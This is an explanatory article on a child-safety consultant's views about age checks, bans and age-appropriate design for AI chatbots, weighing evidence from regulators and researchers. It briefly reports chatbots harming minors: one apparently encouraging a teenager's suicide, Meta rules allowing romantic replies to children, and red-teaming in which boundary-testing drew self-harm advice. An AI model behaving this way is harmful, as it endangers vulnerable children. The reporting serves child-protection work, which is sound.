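# Vaishnavi J on age assurance and age-appropriate design for AI products

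## Who Vaishnavi J is and why she prefers design to exclusion

Vaishnavi J is a child-safety specialist who advises technology companies on products that children and teenagers use. She used to lead youth policy at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and now runs the consulting firm Vyanams Strategies, or Vys. She works on what a company should do about its young users, including those it never meant to attract. Companies could put that question off for a long time, but governments are now deciding it for them, mostly by setting minimum ages for social media. AI chatbots have raised the question again because children quickly began using them, and not only for homework. She thinks a company should generally let children in and build the product to suit them.

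Her first job out of college was at Disney Imagineering, the studio that designs Disney's parks. She told Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving* that she learned there that a company can look after children's safety and still be inventive and successful. She later led child safety work at Google for a region stretching from Asia-Pacific to Africa and Russia, then worked on safety at Twitter in Singapore and San Francisco. At Instagram she was head of safety and wellbeing, a job that grew into head of youth policy across Meta's apps. She founded Vys around the start of 2024.

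Vys sells the work that Vaishnavi J recommends. According to All Tech Is Human's *Vaishnavi J*, it specialises in safety-by-design architecture for younger users, age assurance, and reducing the risks that AI poses to young people. A company that admits children will need far more of this work than one that excludes them, although Vys can earn money from both because excluding children also requires age checks. She also makes a commercial case to clients. In *Safety by Design with Vaishnavi J*, an episode of the Pondering AI podcast from about late 2024, she called safe, age-appropriate products "an incredible driver of growth" and said the market had borne this out, but gave no figures.

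This doesn't make her wrong, and Amnesty International, which has no product consultancy to promote, takes much the same position. In Amnesty International USA's press release *Australia* (2025), Damini Satija called Australia's social media ban "an ineffective quick fix" and asked for better regulation, stronger data protection and better platform design.

Some issues of Quire, the Vys newsletter, are in Vaishnavi J's own voice. Others are news briefings from the firm, which may report an argument without endorsing it. She describes Vys as "the people in the middle" and declined on the podcast to take a view on a children's online safety bill then before the US Congress. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the Australian, British or EU social media bans either, and her general arguments should not be taken as one.

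### The terms

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Age verification checks age against an outside record, such as an identity document. Age estimation works from a physical feature, usually a face in a selfie. Age inference deduces a likely age from account data or behaviour, such as the way someone writes to a chatbot. Whatever the method, the service may need only an age signal, which is a minimal result such as "under 18" or "13 to 15".

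An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules on how services likely to attract children must treat them. Vaishnavi J regards one such code, the UK's Children's Code, as the model for much American legislation. A closely related idea is safety by design, which means considering safety and privacy at every stage of building a product, starting with the decision on what to build.

### Keep children out, or design for them

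Vaishnavi J said on Pondering AI that a company with young people on its service has two options. It can decide that it doesn't want them there and work out how to keep them out, or it can recognise the value they bring and design experiences that suit their age. Doing nothing is not one of the options, even for a company that built its product for adults. She has some sympathy for such companies, which had operated without trouble for a decade and then found in the past few years that they were expected to build for children as well.

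Her case for design begins with the objection that the two camps she says have dominated the debate for 25 years ask little of technology companies. "Tech libertarians" hold that the internet is fine for children as it is, which leaves the companies nothing to fix. Their opponents see technology as the root of all evil and want it out of children's lives, which would leave the companies no children to design for. She finds this odd, given that people designed these products within living memory and can design them differently. She says child safety on social media and gaming platforms improved more in the previous five years than in the 20 before them.

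Companies left parents to do work that the companies had not done themselves. Vaishnavi J gives an example in Vys' *Building a Framework for Designing Age-Appropriate AI*, a May 2024 issue of Quire written in her own voice. After numerous reports found that recommendation systems were leading children to harmful material, companies largely responded by adding parental controls. They had only recently begun to push that material down the rankings or put it behind an age gate.

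Vaishnavi J thinks parents have a role in choosing digital products, and that they should be able to choose them the way they choose baby food. A parent picks among the jars but assumes that none contains sawdust or poison, because someone else has already established a baseline of safety.

Recent survey evidence suggests how little parents can see from where they stand. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used it, 14% said they confided in it. A parent can hardly supervise a habit they don't know about. (A supporter of bans could use the same numbers, of course.)

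Children will use these technologies as adults, and Vaishnavi J doubts that a "magic switch" will go off at 18 and teach them how. She wants them to graduate through technology in stages, as they do through other parts of life.

Vaishnavi J describes a product manager who came to her with a new product, assuming he would have to find a way to keep children off it. She looked into how it worked and told him that children could use it with two or three tweaks. She argues that companies assume by default that they must exclude children, often without checking whether they need to. She doesn't name the product or say what the tweaks were.

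She also thinks design offers more choices than people expect. Discussions of what young people may see or do online usually come down to allowing it or banning it. She called this "a false binary" in All Tech Is Human's *Trust and Safety Leader Interview* in early 2024. In her view, companies can intervene at many points in between.

### The case for exclusion, and where the bans stand

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known argument for exclusion in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), where he holds that the spread of smartphones produced a "great rewiring" of childhood and damaged young people's mental health. In her May 2024 newsletter, Vaishnavi J presented his argument alongside contrary work. Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* that there was no evidence of platforms rewiring children's brains, and Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski found a positive correlation between internet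 use and well-being. Vaishnavi J did not side with the critics, and complained that both sides left companies out. She pointed to the calls to action on the book's website, which were addressed to parents, educators, young people and legislators but not to technology firms. Her criticism of the website is fair, but it is less fair to the book, which has a chapter on what governments and tech companies can do.

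Bill Ready, the chief executive of Pinterest, made a more practical case in a TIME op-ed in March 2026. He urged governments to ban social media for under-16s, arguing that "imperfect protection is better than none". Vys' *White House Unveils National AI Strategy* (2026), one of the firm's news briefings, reported this without taking a side. According to the briefing, Ready also wants clear standards that hold social media companies accountable for age-appropriate experiences, so supporting a ban need not mean excusing the companies.

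In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and X. *Australia's social media ban* (Champness, 2026) explains that the companies must take "reasonable steps" to check ages or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The Vys briefing cites a report by the parental-control company Qustodio that a fifth of under-16 teenagers were still using social media two months after the ban began.

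Other governments have followed anyway. The UK announced its own under-16 ban in June 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026) notes that the plan also includes blocks on livestreaming and stranger contact for under-16s on services well beyond social media. France became the first EU country to ban social media for under-15s that summer, with enforcement due to start in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

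The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, would bar children under 13 across the EU from having social media accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts", which a parent sets up and which come with limited contacts and an hour of screen time a day, according to Smalley's *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law, and the Commission has been gathering feedback on the text.

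The proposal sets a minimum age for social media but not for AI. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that AI companions and chatbots would instead be off by default for minors, and providers could not let them simulate relationships in ways that might create emotional dependency. An AI companion here is a chatbot designed for continuing social or emotional conversation, but the dependency rule would also cover general-purpose chatbots. Some in Brussels had wanted stricter rules. European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* records that in October 2025 a parliamentary committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a report backing a minimum age of 16 for both AI companions and social media without parental consent.

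Character.AI, which lets people talk to customisable characters, acted without waiting for a law. In late October 2025 it announced that by November 25 it would identify users under 18, stop them having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and give them a separate experience. The decision followed lawsuits from families whose teenagers had suffered mental health crises or died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported disagreement on the families' side. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of them, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Megan Garcia, who sued after her son's death, called the age verification plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work.

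### How far her arguments reach

Vaishnavi J argues against removing technology from children's lives, but most of these measures are narrower than that. Their supporters want only to keep certain products from children of certain ages, and some of her arguments are stronger than others against that goal.

The weakest objection here is that exclusion excuses the makers. It would apply to a ban that requires nothing of companies, but Australia's puts the legal duty on them. European proposals go further. An expert panel that advised the Commission in July 2026 wanted providers, including those of AI companions, kept away from under-13s until they could show that their services were safe by design. Exclusion would then apply to companies that had not done the design work. Tech Policy Press' *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children* describes this as a reversal of the burden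 of proof. The KIDS Act would likewise make very large platforms demonstrate safety and submit compliance plans to independent auditors before launching relevant features.

The charge is still partly valid against an age limit alone. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project told Bloomberg Law that Character.AI's ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. A company can fully comply with an age limit without changing the product for anyone old enough to use it.

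The baby food analogy supports some bans. Parents can trust the jars on the shelf because someone keeps contaminated ones off it. Vaishnavi J accepts this principle. On Pondering AI, she said of warning labels that society does not put them on products that are "fundamentally unsafe" for consumers, and that government and industry have a role in regulating access to such products. The remaining disagreement is about which products are fundamentally unsafe, and the analogy can't settle that.

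Her point about graduating into technology would be strong against a rule that kept everyone under 18 from using any chatbot. It would be much weaker against a ban on open-ended companion chat, because a 15-year-old could still learn to use AI for schoolwork or coding. The EU's mini accounts are also a kind of graduation, though a limited one. The product manager's story is good evidence that a company should examine a product's risks before excluding minors. But the product in that story was nearly harmless, so it isn't evidence about products whose main function is the risk.

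Her claim that regulators and companies tend to overlook the options in between does count against a narrow ban. She applied it to AI companions in September 2025, after Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots. She warned Navaroli that such exposés send people "barreling down this path" towards banning all AI companions before they have understood the problem or the range of solutions. She did not say that every companion is fit for children, but her warning applies even to a risky product, since a company might be able to remove the dangerous feature and keep the rest.

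Others oppose blanket bans for reasons Vaishnavi J might not welcome. Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and criticises many for copying age verification and bans from social media. The paper's alternatives include targeted safeguards and industry standards, but also a good deal of parental control, which Vaishnavi J thinks companies have hidden behind for too long.

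Someone has to show that the middle options work. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. If a company can't yet tell whether its redesigned companion makes a 13-year-old dependent, Ready's preference for imperfect protection looks stronger for that product than for social media in general, and those who prefer design have to show otherwise.

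## Checking users' ages without giving up their privacy

A company that designs for children has to know which of its users are children. In *Stuck in the Middleware with Youth*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Vaishnavi J said that age verification is "here to stay" regardless of anyone's philosophical views on it, so every company needs a strategy for it. She recalled that Vys got a lot of pushback when it predicted this in January 2025, partly from people who thought the question was still open. In July 2025 the firm published an Age Assurance Implementation Handbook, which she described as a practical how-to guide for companies.

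In January 2025, Vys' *What will influence companies' child safety roadmaps in 2025?* advised companies to build a privacy-preserving strategy that could adapt to each region's laws, so that they would not be shut out of an important market. By March 2026, Vys was describing age assurance as "becoming infrastructural". IEEE Standards Association's *Trends in Online Age Verification for 2026* similarly describes a shift from optional safeguard to basic digital infrastructure. Both organisations have an interest in this prediction, since Vys sells advice on age checks and the IEEE promotes a standard for them, but new laws have so far proved them right.

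### Deciding whether to check

A company can sometimes avoid the need for age checks by changing its product. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, social media services must use "highly effective" checks to keep children away from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content, but only if their terms allow some of that material. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, which enforces the Act, describes five social media services that check only users who try to open something reserved for adults. The services said they did this partly to collect less data, and only a small share of their users completed a check.

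Vaishnavi J generally objects to all-or-nothing choices, and she thinks age checks can do more than shut children out. A few weeks after the British checks began on July 25, 2025, she told Navaroli that a company that knows a user's age can, for example, show them something with a warning. Many critics had assumed the checks would simply exclude children, and news articles were predicting that children would lose important information about health, identity and sexuality. She said that children are supposed to have this information and that cutting them off from it is "a failure of policy development and product development". She held regulators partly responsible, and had just complained in Quire that Ofcom's guidance on bullying was so broad that a company would have to restrict far too much speech to be sure of complying.

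By December she had examples of over-restriction. She said on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that some platforms had blocked lawful forums on mental health and sex education because that was easier than working out where regulators would draw the line. This complicates her argument a little, because if vague rules make blocking the easiest way to comply, a more accurate age check will just block teenagers more reliably. In an Ofcom survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, 11% said they could no longer use something they once had. The question covered everything from livestreaming to whole apps, so the result doesn't show how many of them lost useful information.

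Milder responses also have a practical advantage, because minors may have less reason to evade a check if it takes little away from them. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, distinguishes between checks that block minors and checks that give them safer defaults.

### Choosing a method

All the main methods have serious weaknesses. An identity document gives an exact birth date, but many minors don't have one. Nearly anyone can take a selfie, but software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Rescorla and colleagues cite tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the best of 33 systems were wrong by an average of 2.7 years on photographs of visa applicants. Yoti, an age-check company, has an average error of about a year for 18-year-olds photographed on phones. Even that error is too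 large near the age limit. In Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, Yoti's system classified a quarter of 17-year-olds as adults and more than half of 18-year-olds as minors.

A user who tries again may also get a different result. NIST ran 13 algorithms on a one-minute video of a 58-year-old man, and his estimated age varied from frame to frame. Rescorla and colleagues think many users close to an age limit could get past it with a few attempts.

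Age inference requires nothing from the user, which is much of its appeal. But it needs a record of behaviour, so new users get the default experience until the system has enough data. There is little independent research on its accuracy. Ofcom attempted a rough test by comparing the number of users that four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some of the services' figures were consistently lower. Ofcom's estimates included visitors who weren't logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but it concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users.

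Vaishnavi J thinks companies should stop looking for one perfect method and instead combine several imperfect ones, so that each catches some of what the others miss. She calls this the "Swiss cheese" method. Rescorla and colleagues agree that no single method is enough, and Ofcom found that services used three on average.

But the cheese analogy assumes that a child has to get through every slice. Services often offer their methods as alternatives, and then, as Rescorla and colleagues point out, someone determined to get in can try each method until one lets them through. So a company has to find out how many minors fail all the methods, because testing each one separately won't show how well the whole system works.

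### Who should do the checking

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026) separates three jobs: assessing a user's age, passing the result to the service, and applying the right protections. Different companies can do each job. For instance, an app store could assess the user's age and pass the result to the app, which would then apply the protections.

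Vys noted in January 2025 that device-level age checks were gaining traction. Vaishnavi J was more enthusiastic in December, when she was asked about a US bill that would make app stores check ages. "I really love the idea of interventions that are deeper in the stack," she said. Every app in the store would get the age signal, including apps from small developers who couldn't easily build their own check. She also gave the privacy argument that one company would know the user's age instead of 20.

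She had several reservations. A central database of ages is a "honeypot" for hackers. Children often share devices and accounts. If a wrong age signal leads to a child being harmed, nobody has settled whether the app store that sent it or the product that relied on it is liable. And an app store can't check people who use a product through a web browser or a games console.

Opponents of app-store checks mainly object that a user could avoid them by opening the same service in a browser. For that reason, New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* prefers checks by the service itself. ITIF's *App Stores Shouldn't Have to Parent the Internet* (2026) adds that app-store checks would undermine anonymity and adults' access to legal content. It favors optional parental controls on the device instead. Vaishnavi J regards parental controls as a small part of child safety, partly because a child may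 use seven to nine apps, each with its own controls. Controls on the device would at least address that problem.

Her worry about honeypots depends on where the data sits. It applies to a store that keeps everyone's proof of age on its servers, and much less to a phone that holds the proof itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *Age Assurance* (2026) gives the example of Miles, a 16-year-old who wants to use the 16+ features of a gaming service. His phone holds an age credential and releases the signal only after someone enters his PIN or pattern or passes a biometric check. If he lends the phone to his 15-year-old friend James, James can't use those features. (This assumes that James doesn't know the PIN.)

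Rescorla and colleagues rate two designs as the most private. In one, the device enforces the age limit. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a user is old enough without revealing anything else. Both designs prevent the age-check company and the service from learning who the user is. But few services use them yet, and device-based enforcement fails if a child can use an unrestricted device, and most desktop computers are unrestricted.

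### What a check leaves behind

Most age checks today run on a server, often an outside company's. That company typically learns the user's name or face and which service they want to use, and no technical barrier stops it from keeping this information or matching it with the service's records. Preventing evasion can make the problem worse, because the company has to remember who failed a selfie check to stop them from trying again, and those people are more likely to be children.

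A client therefore depends heavily on the quality of its vendor. Vaishnavi J said on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that there are many certifications and badges but no clear gold standard. She worries about a race to the bottom in which companies buy the cheapest option. Open Rights Group's *Regulating Age Verification* (2025) similarly argues that the Online Safety Act encourages poor security and privacy because it sets no minimum standard for age assurance and relies on data protection law instead.

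Vaishnavi J's clearest statement about privacy is on encryption. End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read it, and some child-safety campaigners want companies to be able to break that encryption. She told Navaroli that privacy in messaging is a critical right for children as well as adults, and that there are better ways to protect children. She would look at how a stranger came to be talking to the child. For example, if the stranger is also in contact with a user the company has already flagged, the company can act on that and leave the messages private.

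This doesn't give children complete privacy, since the company still has to keep and analyse records of who contacts whom. It also does little about harm that begins between people who know each other offline. But it uses the less revealing information first, and a company could do the same with age checks. Some large platforms have moved away from encryption. Vys reported in March 2026 that Meta was removing it from Instagram's direct messages, citing limited use.

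### What an error costs

Services that estimate ages often use a buffer, accepting only people who look well over the limit and asking everyone else for better proof. According to the Australian trial, a two-year buffer is typical. The Future of Privacy Forum's example puts three years on either side of 16, so a selfie isn't enough for anyone who appears to be between 13 and 19. Most teenagers, including Miles, will fall into this range and need a fallback. For limits below 18, Rescorla and colleagues think the most practical fallback will often be a parent's word. A service can sometimes confirm that the person giving it is an adult, but it is much harder to confirm that they are the child's parent.

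Even a check that sounds accurate will wrongly flag many adults. For example, if a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, a check that catches 95% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults will flag 45,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The check flags 140,000 people, of whom 45,000, or 32%, are adults. The proportion is so high because there are nine times as many adults as minors to misclassify. If only 10,000 of the million users were minors, the same check would flag 9,500 minors and 49,500 adults, so adults would make up 84% of the people flagged.

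How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged users. If they get milder defaults, 45,000 adults have a more cautious product until they correct the mistake, which is annoying but manageable for most of them. If they have to show identity papers, the service asks 45,000 adults for documents it had no reason to want, and many of the 95,000 flagged minors won't have any to show. In both cases, the 5,000 minors it missed get the adult product. A stricter setting would catch more of them but also flag more adults, which is acceptable only if a wrong flag does little harm.

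In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. When Discord later announced that it would require age verification from March 2026, many users threatened to leave, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* (2026).

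The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has published ten arguments against age verification. Pixel Envy's *Hidden Dangers of Age Verification*, a blogger's response to the list, highlights the argument that the people who will struggle most with the checks already face discrimination. The technical evidence partly supports this. Face estimation is more accurate for people with lighter skin and usually less accurate for women. Someone who covers their face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a selfie or a photo ID. The 45,000 adults in the example would therefore not be a random sample. Milder defaults would make a wrong flag less harmful, but these groups would still get a disproportionate share of wrong flags.

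A good appeals process would help, but many services don't have one. Ofcom found that some users could only retry the method that had just failed, and only six of the 32 services it studied supplied figures on successful appeals. Australia's regulator wants platforms to layer their checks and give people an accessible and timely way to have a wrong result reviewed, according to Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance*.

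### Judging checks by ordinary use

Vaishnavi J was amused by how many age assurance experts had appeared within three weeks of the British checks starting. Some pointed to hacks and spoofs as proof that the checks didn't work. She replied that a person who tries to hack a system 500 times is not an ordinary teenager or adult, and that such failures should be weighed against the system's wider success. That standard is reasonable, but her evidence of success was that companies had put the checks in place for a wide range of people, which shows adoption but not accuracy.

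The evidence since then is mixed. The services in Ofcom's study completed over 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the first half. Only 5% of children said they had recently used a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise a user's location, to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have admitted it. Traffic to pornography sites that introduced checks fell sharply, but almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no checks.

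On social media, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in a four-week period in late 2025, compared with 70% before the checks began. Age checks aren't solely responsible for that result, since moderation and recommendation systems also affect what children see. The dating apps are a better test of age checks because they are supposed to keep minors out completely. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May. The sample was small, and the apps have since begun to tighten their checks.

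Many ways around an age check take little persistence. One person got past Discord's selfie check by holding a video game character up to the camera and making it change expression. In Australia, 34% of parents and carers said they were willing to help children evade the ban on social media for under-16s, and Vys reported in March 2026 that three of the 15 most downloaded apps on the App Store there were VPNs. A fifth of under-16s were still using social media two months into the ban, and they can't all have had advanced technical skills.

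Age checks should still be judged by how well they work in ordinary use, but they don't work nearly as well there as Vaishnavi J suggested. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no system can stop every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults.

### How chatbots learn ages now

Chatbot companies have mostly turned to age inference. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would start predicting which accounts belonged to under-18s. In August the company launched a separate version for them, which, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically gives to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The system's signals include the topics a person discusses, the times they use the app and the age of the account, according to Notebookcheck. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces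 age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* (2026) explains that adults wrongly classified as under 18 can regain full access with a selfie check run by an outside company, Persona.

Vaishnavi J does not appear to have commented publicly on ChatGPT for Teens, but the design has much in common with her September 2025 argument. The age signal changes what teenagers get and doesn't shut them out, so an adult mistaken for a teenager loses fairly little. The design is harder to reconcile with her approach to privacy. A messaging company can look at how two people met without examining their conversation. With a chatbot, the conversation is one of the main sources of evidence of a user's age, and some children confide in the chatbot. OpenAI already holds this data, but Rescorla and colleagues note that users may not expect a company to work out their age from information they gave it for another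 purpose.

It is also unclear how well the system works. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Proton, which sells privacy software, quotes Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that OpenAI had made important commitments but needed evidence that they work.

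Another criticism is that accounts are optional. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in 2024, and the system has no stated age or account history to use for a signed-out child. A child with an account can also open a new one with no history. Ofcom expects social media services that infer ages to protect everyone they have not yet identified as an adult. Two of the four services it examined said they restricted sensitive content for all signed-out visitors. A chatbot company could do the same, but signed-out adults would also get the restricted version.

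## Setting defaults and responses for children in an AI product

Once a company knows that a user is 13, it has to decide which defaults and responses are appropriate for a 13-year-old. Vaishnavi J's fullest public answer is a framework for age-appropriate AI, which Vys developed for a client and published in abridged form in May 2024.

### The Vys framework

Vys started by listing the tasks that large models can perform for children. It then considered which of a child's rights most need protecting at each age and stage of development, and looked for ways to reduce the risks. Starting with tasks makes sense because the same model can explain fractions to a girl and pretend to be her boyfriend, and a company that only asks whether "AI" is safe for her will miss the difference.

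Vys sorts the rights into four categories: privacy and expression, fairness and equity, safety and wellbeing, and transparency and accountability. Its sources included UNICEF's draft guidance on AI policy for children, the EU AI Act, the UK Children's Code and a UN document on children's rights known as general comment No. 25. Vaishnavi J interprets safety broadly. On Pondering AI, she listed severe harms such as grooming, sexual exploitation, suicide and eating disorders, but also a child's everyday anxiety and whether AI gives them any real support.

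According to the newsletter, the categories overlap. Transparency can help uphold fairness, for instance, and fairness helps protect a child's expression. A product team will have more trouble when two of these rights conflict. If a chatbot tells a mother what her son has been asking, he may be safer, but he has lost some privacy.

The full version has finer age ranges, covers specific aspects of AI models and adds a model of product development. Vys left these out of the public newsletter, so outsiders can't check exactly where the age ranges begin and end.

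### Reminders, companions and personalisation

The public framework's measures include repeatedly reminding children that the model they are talking to is not human. On Pondering AI, Vaishnavi J called this a baseline and said that such reminders were "few and far between" in most chatbots. She considered them necessary because children form emotional attachments to all sorts of things, including technology, as research on Siri and Alexa had already shown.

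Lawmakers also support the idea. According to The Record, a package of child-safety measures that the US House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A Pennsylvania bill would place a similar requirement on companion apps, according to Farrell's *Congress Continues Debates Over the KIDS Act and KOSA*, a mid-2026 issue of Quire that an intern drafted and Vys consultants reviewed.

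Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can correct a child's false beliefs about it. In *A Conversation with Vaishnavi J on Chatbots*, a September 2025 interview with the Family Online Safety Institute, she worried that children would mistake a chatbot's fluency for understanding or think that it cared about them. But a child may know that a chatbot is software and still depend on it. She said that even adults treat chatbots as companions, and most of them presumably know what they are talking to. The research she cited shows that people become attached to machines, but it doesn't establish that reminders prevent this attachment. Reminders could even hurt a lonely teenager who turned to the chatbot because nobody else was available. A company that uses reminders should therefore measure whether they reduce dependence, and not just whether users can say that the chatbot isn't human.

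In January 2025, Vys advised companies to restrict companion features by age so that they focus on education or entertainment. This is stricter than a reminder, but "entertainment" is broad enough to include roleplay with a flirtatious vampire. The advice would work better if it ruled out simulated romance and emotional dependence directly, as the European Commission tries to do in its proposal. Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) goes further and supports banning AI companions for everyone under 18. The practical difference may be small, since a chatbot limited to education would barely function as a companion.

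Rules for companion apps would also miss most of the children who use chatbots. UTS (2026), an Australian university, cites an official report in which 79% of Australian 10- to 17-year-olds had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Of the children who had used either, one in five said they used them daily for advice on topics such as physical health, feelings and mental health. Many of those conversations must take place in general-purpose chatbots.

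The safeguards she recommended to FOSI also apply to these ordinary chatbots. She wanted clear age-appropriate defaults, limits on personalisation, and chatbots that refuse potentially harmful questions or redirect them to more reliable resources. She also wanted the chatbots to nudge students back to their parents for important questions, and independent experts to test the chatbots.

Limits on personalisation need some care, because in the same interview she praised tutoring chatbots for personalised explanations that match a child's pace. A company could resolve this by letting the chatbot remember that a child struggles with long division, but not that they feel left out at school. The drawback is that the chatbot then couldn't detect when a child's distress had lasted for weeks.

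The host of Pondering AI asked Vaishnavi J how safety by design might have changed things for a child who had recently died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Neither of them named the company, but the case appears to be that of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. The Vys newsletter wrote in January 2025 that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his life. Vaishnavi J called the death awful and said safety by design offered several ways that could have averted something like it. She went through the four categories and gave the reminders as her practical example.

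A reminder is too limited an answer for such a serious case, because it doesn't establish what the chatbot should do when a boy says he wants to die or who should be told. She discussed such responses further a year later.

### What a written rule leaves open

The Meta chatbot rules that Reuters published in August 2025 became notorious for allowing "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, as Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (2025) recounts.

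Vaishnavi J stressed to Navaroli that she had left Meta long before and was speaking only for herself. She finds it interesting but "really incomplete" to read any chatbot policy without knowing how the company enforces it, including whether it looks for violations in advance, which decisions it automates, and when it sends cases to a human reviewer.

The reader would also need to know the remediation, which is what the product does when a conversation reaches the limit set by the policy. Her example was a rule against using sexual language towards a young child. The chatbot could refuse to answer, deflect, tell the child to talk to an adult, or offer guidance and education. The rule allows all four responses, which would be very different experiences for the child.

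This is a good point about prohibitions, but the scandal was about a permission. If the rules class a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, the reply breaks no rule and no remediation follows. Better enforcement would only make the chatbot follow a bad rule more reliably. She didn't defend the rule, and missing context could still matter if, for example, another system blocked such replies. But the public could reasonably object to the permission without knowing that context.

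A good rule doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will behave well. Vaishnavi J told FOSI that a chatbot can give a safe answer to a harmless question one time and a biased or misleading answer the next. When Vys tried to make AI models misbehave, it found that children's natural curiosity and boundary-testing could sometimes lead a chatbot to give advice on self-harm.

### One question at three ages

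Suppose three users of a homework chatbot, aged 10, 14 and 17, each ask how to lose a lot of weight in two weeks by hardly eating. (This example doesn't come from Vaishnavi J or Vys.) The chatbot could respond in any of the four ways she described.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: it declines to answer | The child gets no dieting method from the chatbot | The child learns nothing and may look somewhere worse |
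| Deflection: it goes back to the homework | A child who is merely curious moves on without any fuss | A child in trouble gets no help and may not realise that the chatbot dodged the question |
| Education: it explains why extreme dieting is dangerous | The child gets true information and a reason to stop | Careless detail can double as instructions |
| Referral: it suggests talking to an adult | Someone who can see whether the child is eating may get involved | The child may have no adult they trust, or may stop asking |

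None of the three should get a diet plan. This also makes a wrong age signal less dangerous, because a 14-year-old mistaken for a 17-year-old will get a fuller explanation but still no diet plan.

The 10-year-old may just be repeating something from a video. A sentence or two about why growing bodies need food, with a suggestion to ask a parent or a school nurse, is probably enough. Deflecting the question would do little harm to most children this age, but the chatbot can't tell which of them are only curious. A long explanation of eating disorders could introduce ideas the child didn't have.

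A refusal is riskier for the 14-year-old, who can easily get an answer on a forum instead. She needs an honest explanation of the dangers, without target weights, calorie figures or techniques. She also needs a choice of people to talk to, including a doctor or a helpline, because the parent she would otherwise turn to may be the one who comments on her weight.

The 17-year-old may be writing a biology essay on starvation, and refusing to answer would then defeat the product's purpose. The chatbot can explain in detail what starvation does to the heart and bones, and can mention where to get help without insisting on it.

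But age alone can't determine the response. If the 17-year-old adds that he hasn't eaten since Tuesday, he needs help more urgently than a curious 10-year-old does, so signs of danger have to override the usual response for his age. The company should also ask its chatbot the question hundreds of times, with different wording and persistent follow-ups, before it relies on any of these responses.

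### What a design code or a duty of care would add

Companies can ignore all this advice unless the law makes them act. Lawmakers can compel them with a design code or a duty of care. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps against certain harms but let it decide how. The UK has both. The software industry group SIIA notes that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, created the Children's Code, and that the Online Safety Act of 2023 added a duty of care. In the US, the privacy group EPIC has published a model design code for lawmakers as an alternative to social media bans.

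Vaishnavi J says product managers often ask Vys to tell them what to build. A code comes closer to that than a duty of care, which leaves them more to work out themselves. But a code can only cover problems its writers anticipated, and few people who wrote rules for social media were thinking about a homework chatbot that gives diet advice.

When the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act (KOSPA) was before Congress in late 2024, Vaishnavi J explained that under its duty of care, companies would have to review their design processes to make sure they didn't worsen harms such as anxiety, depression and bullying. The Senate had passed the bill by 91 votes to 3. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act*, the bill also required particular design safeguards and prohibited targeted advertising to children and teenagers.

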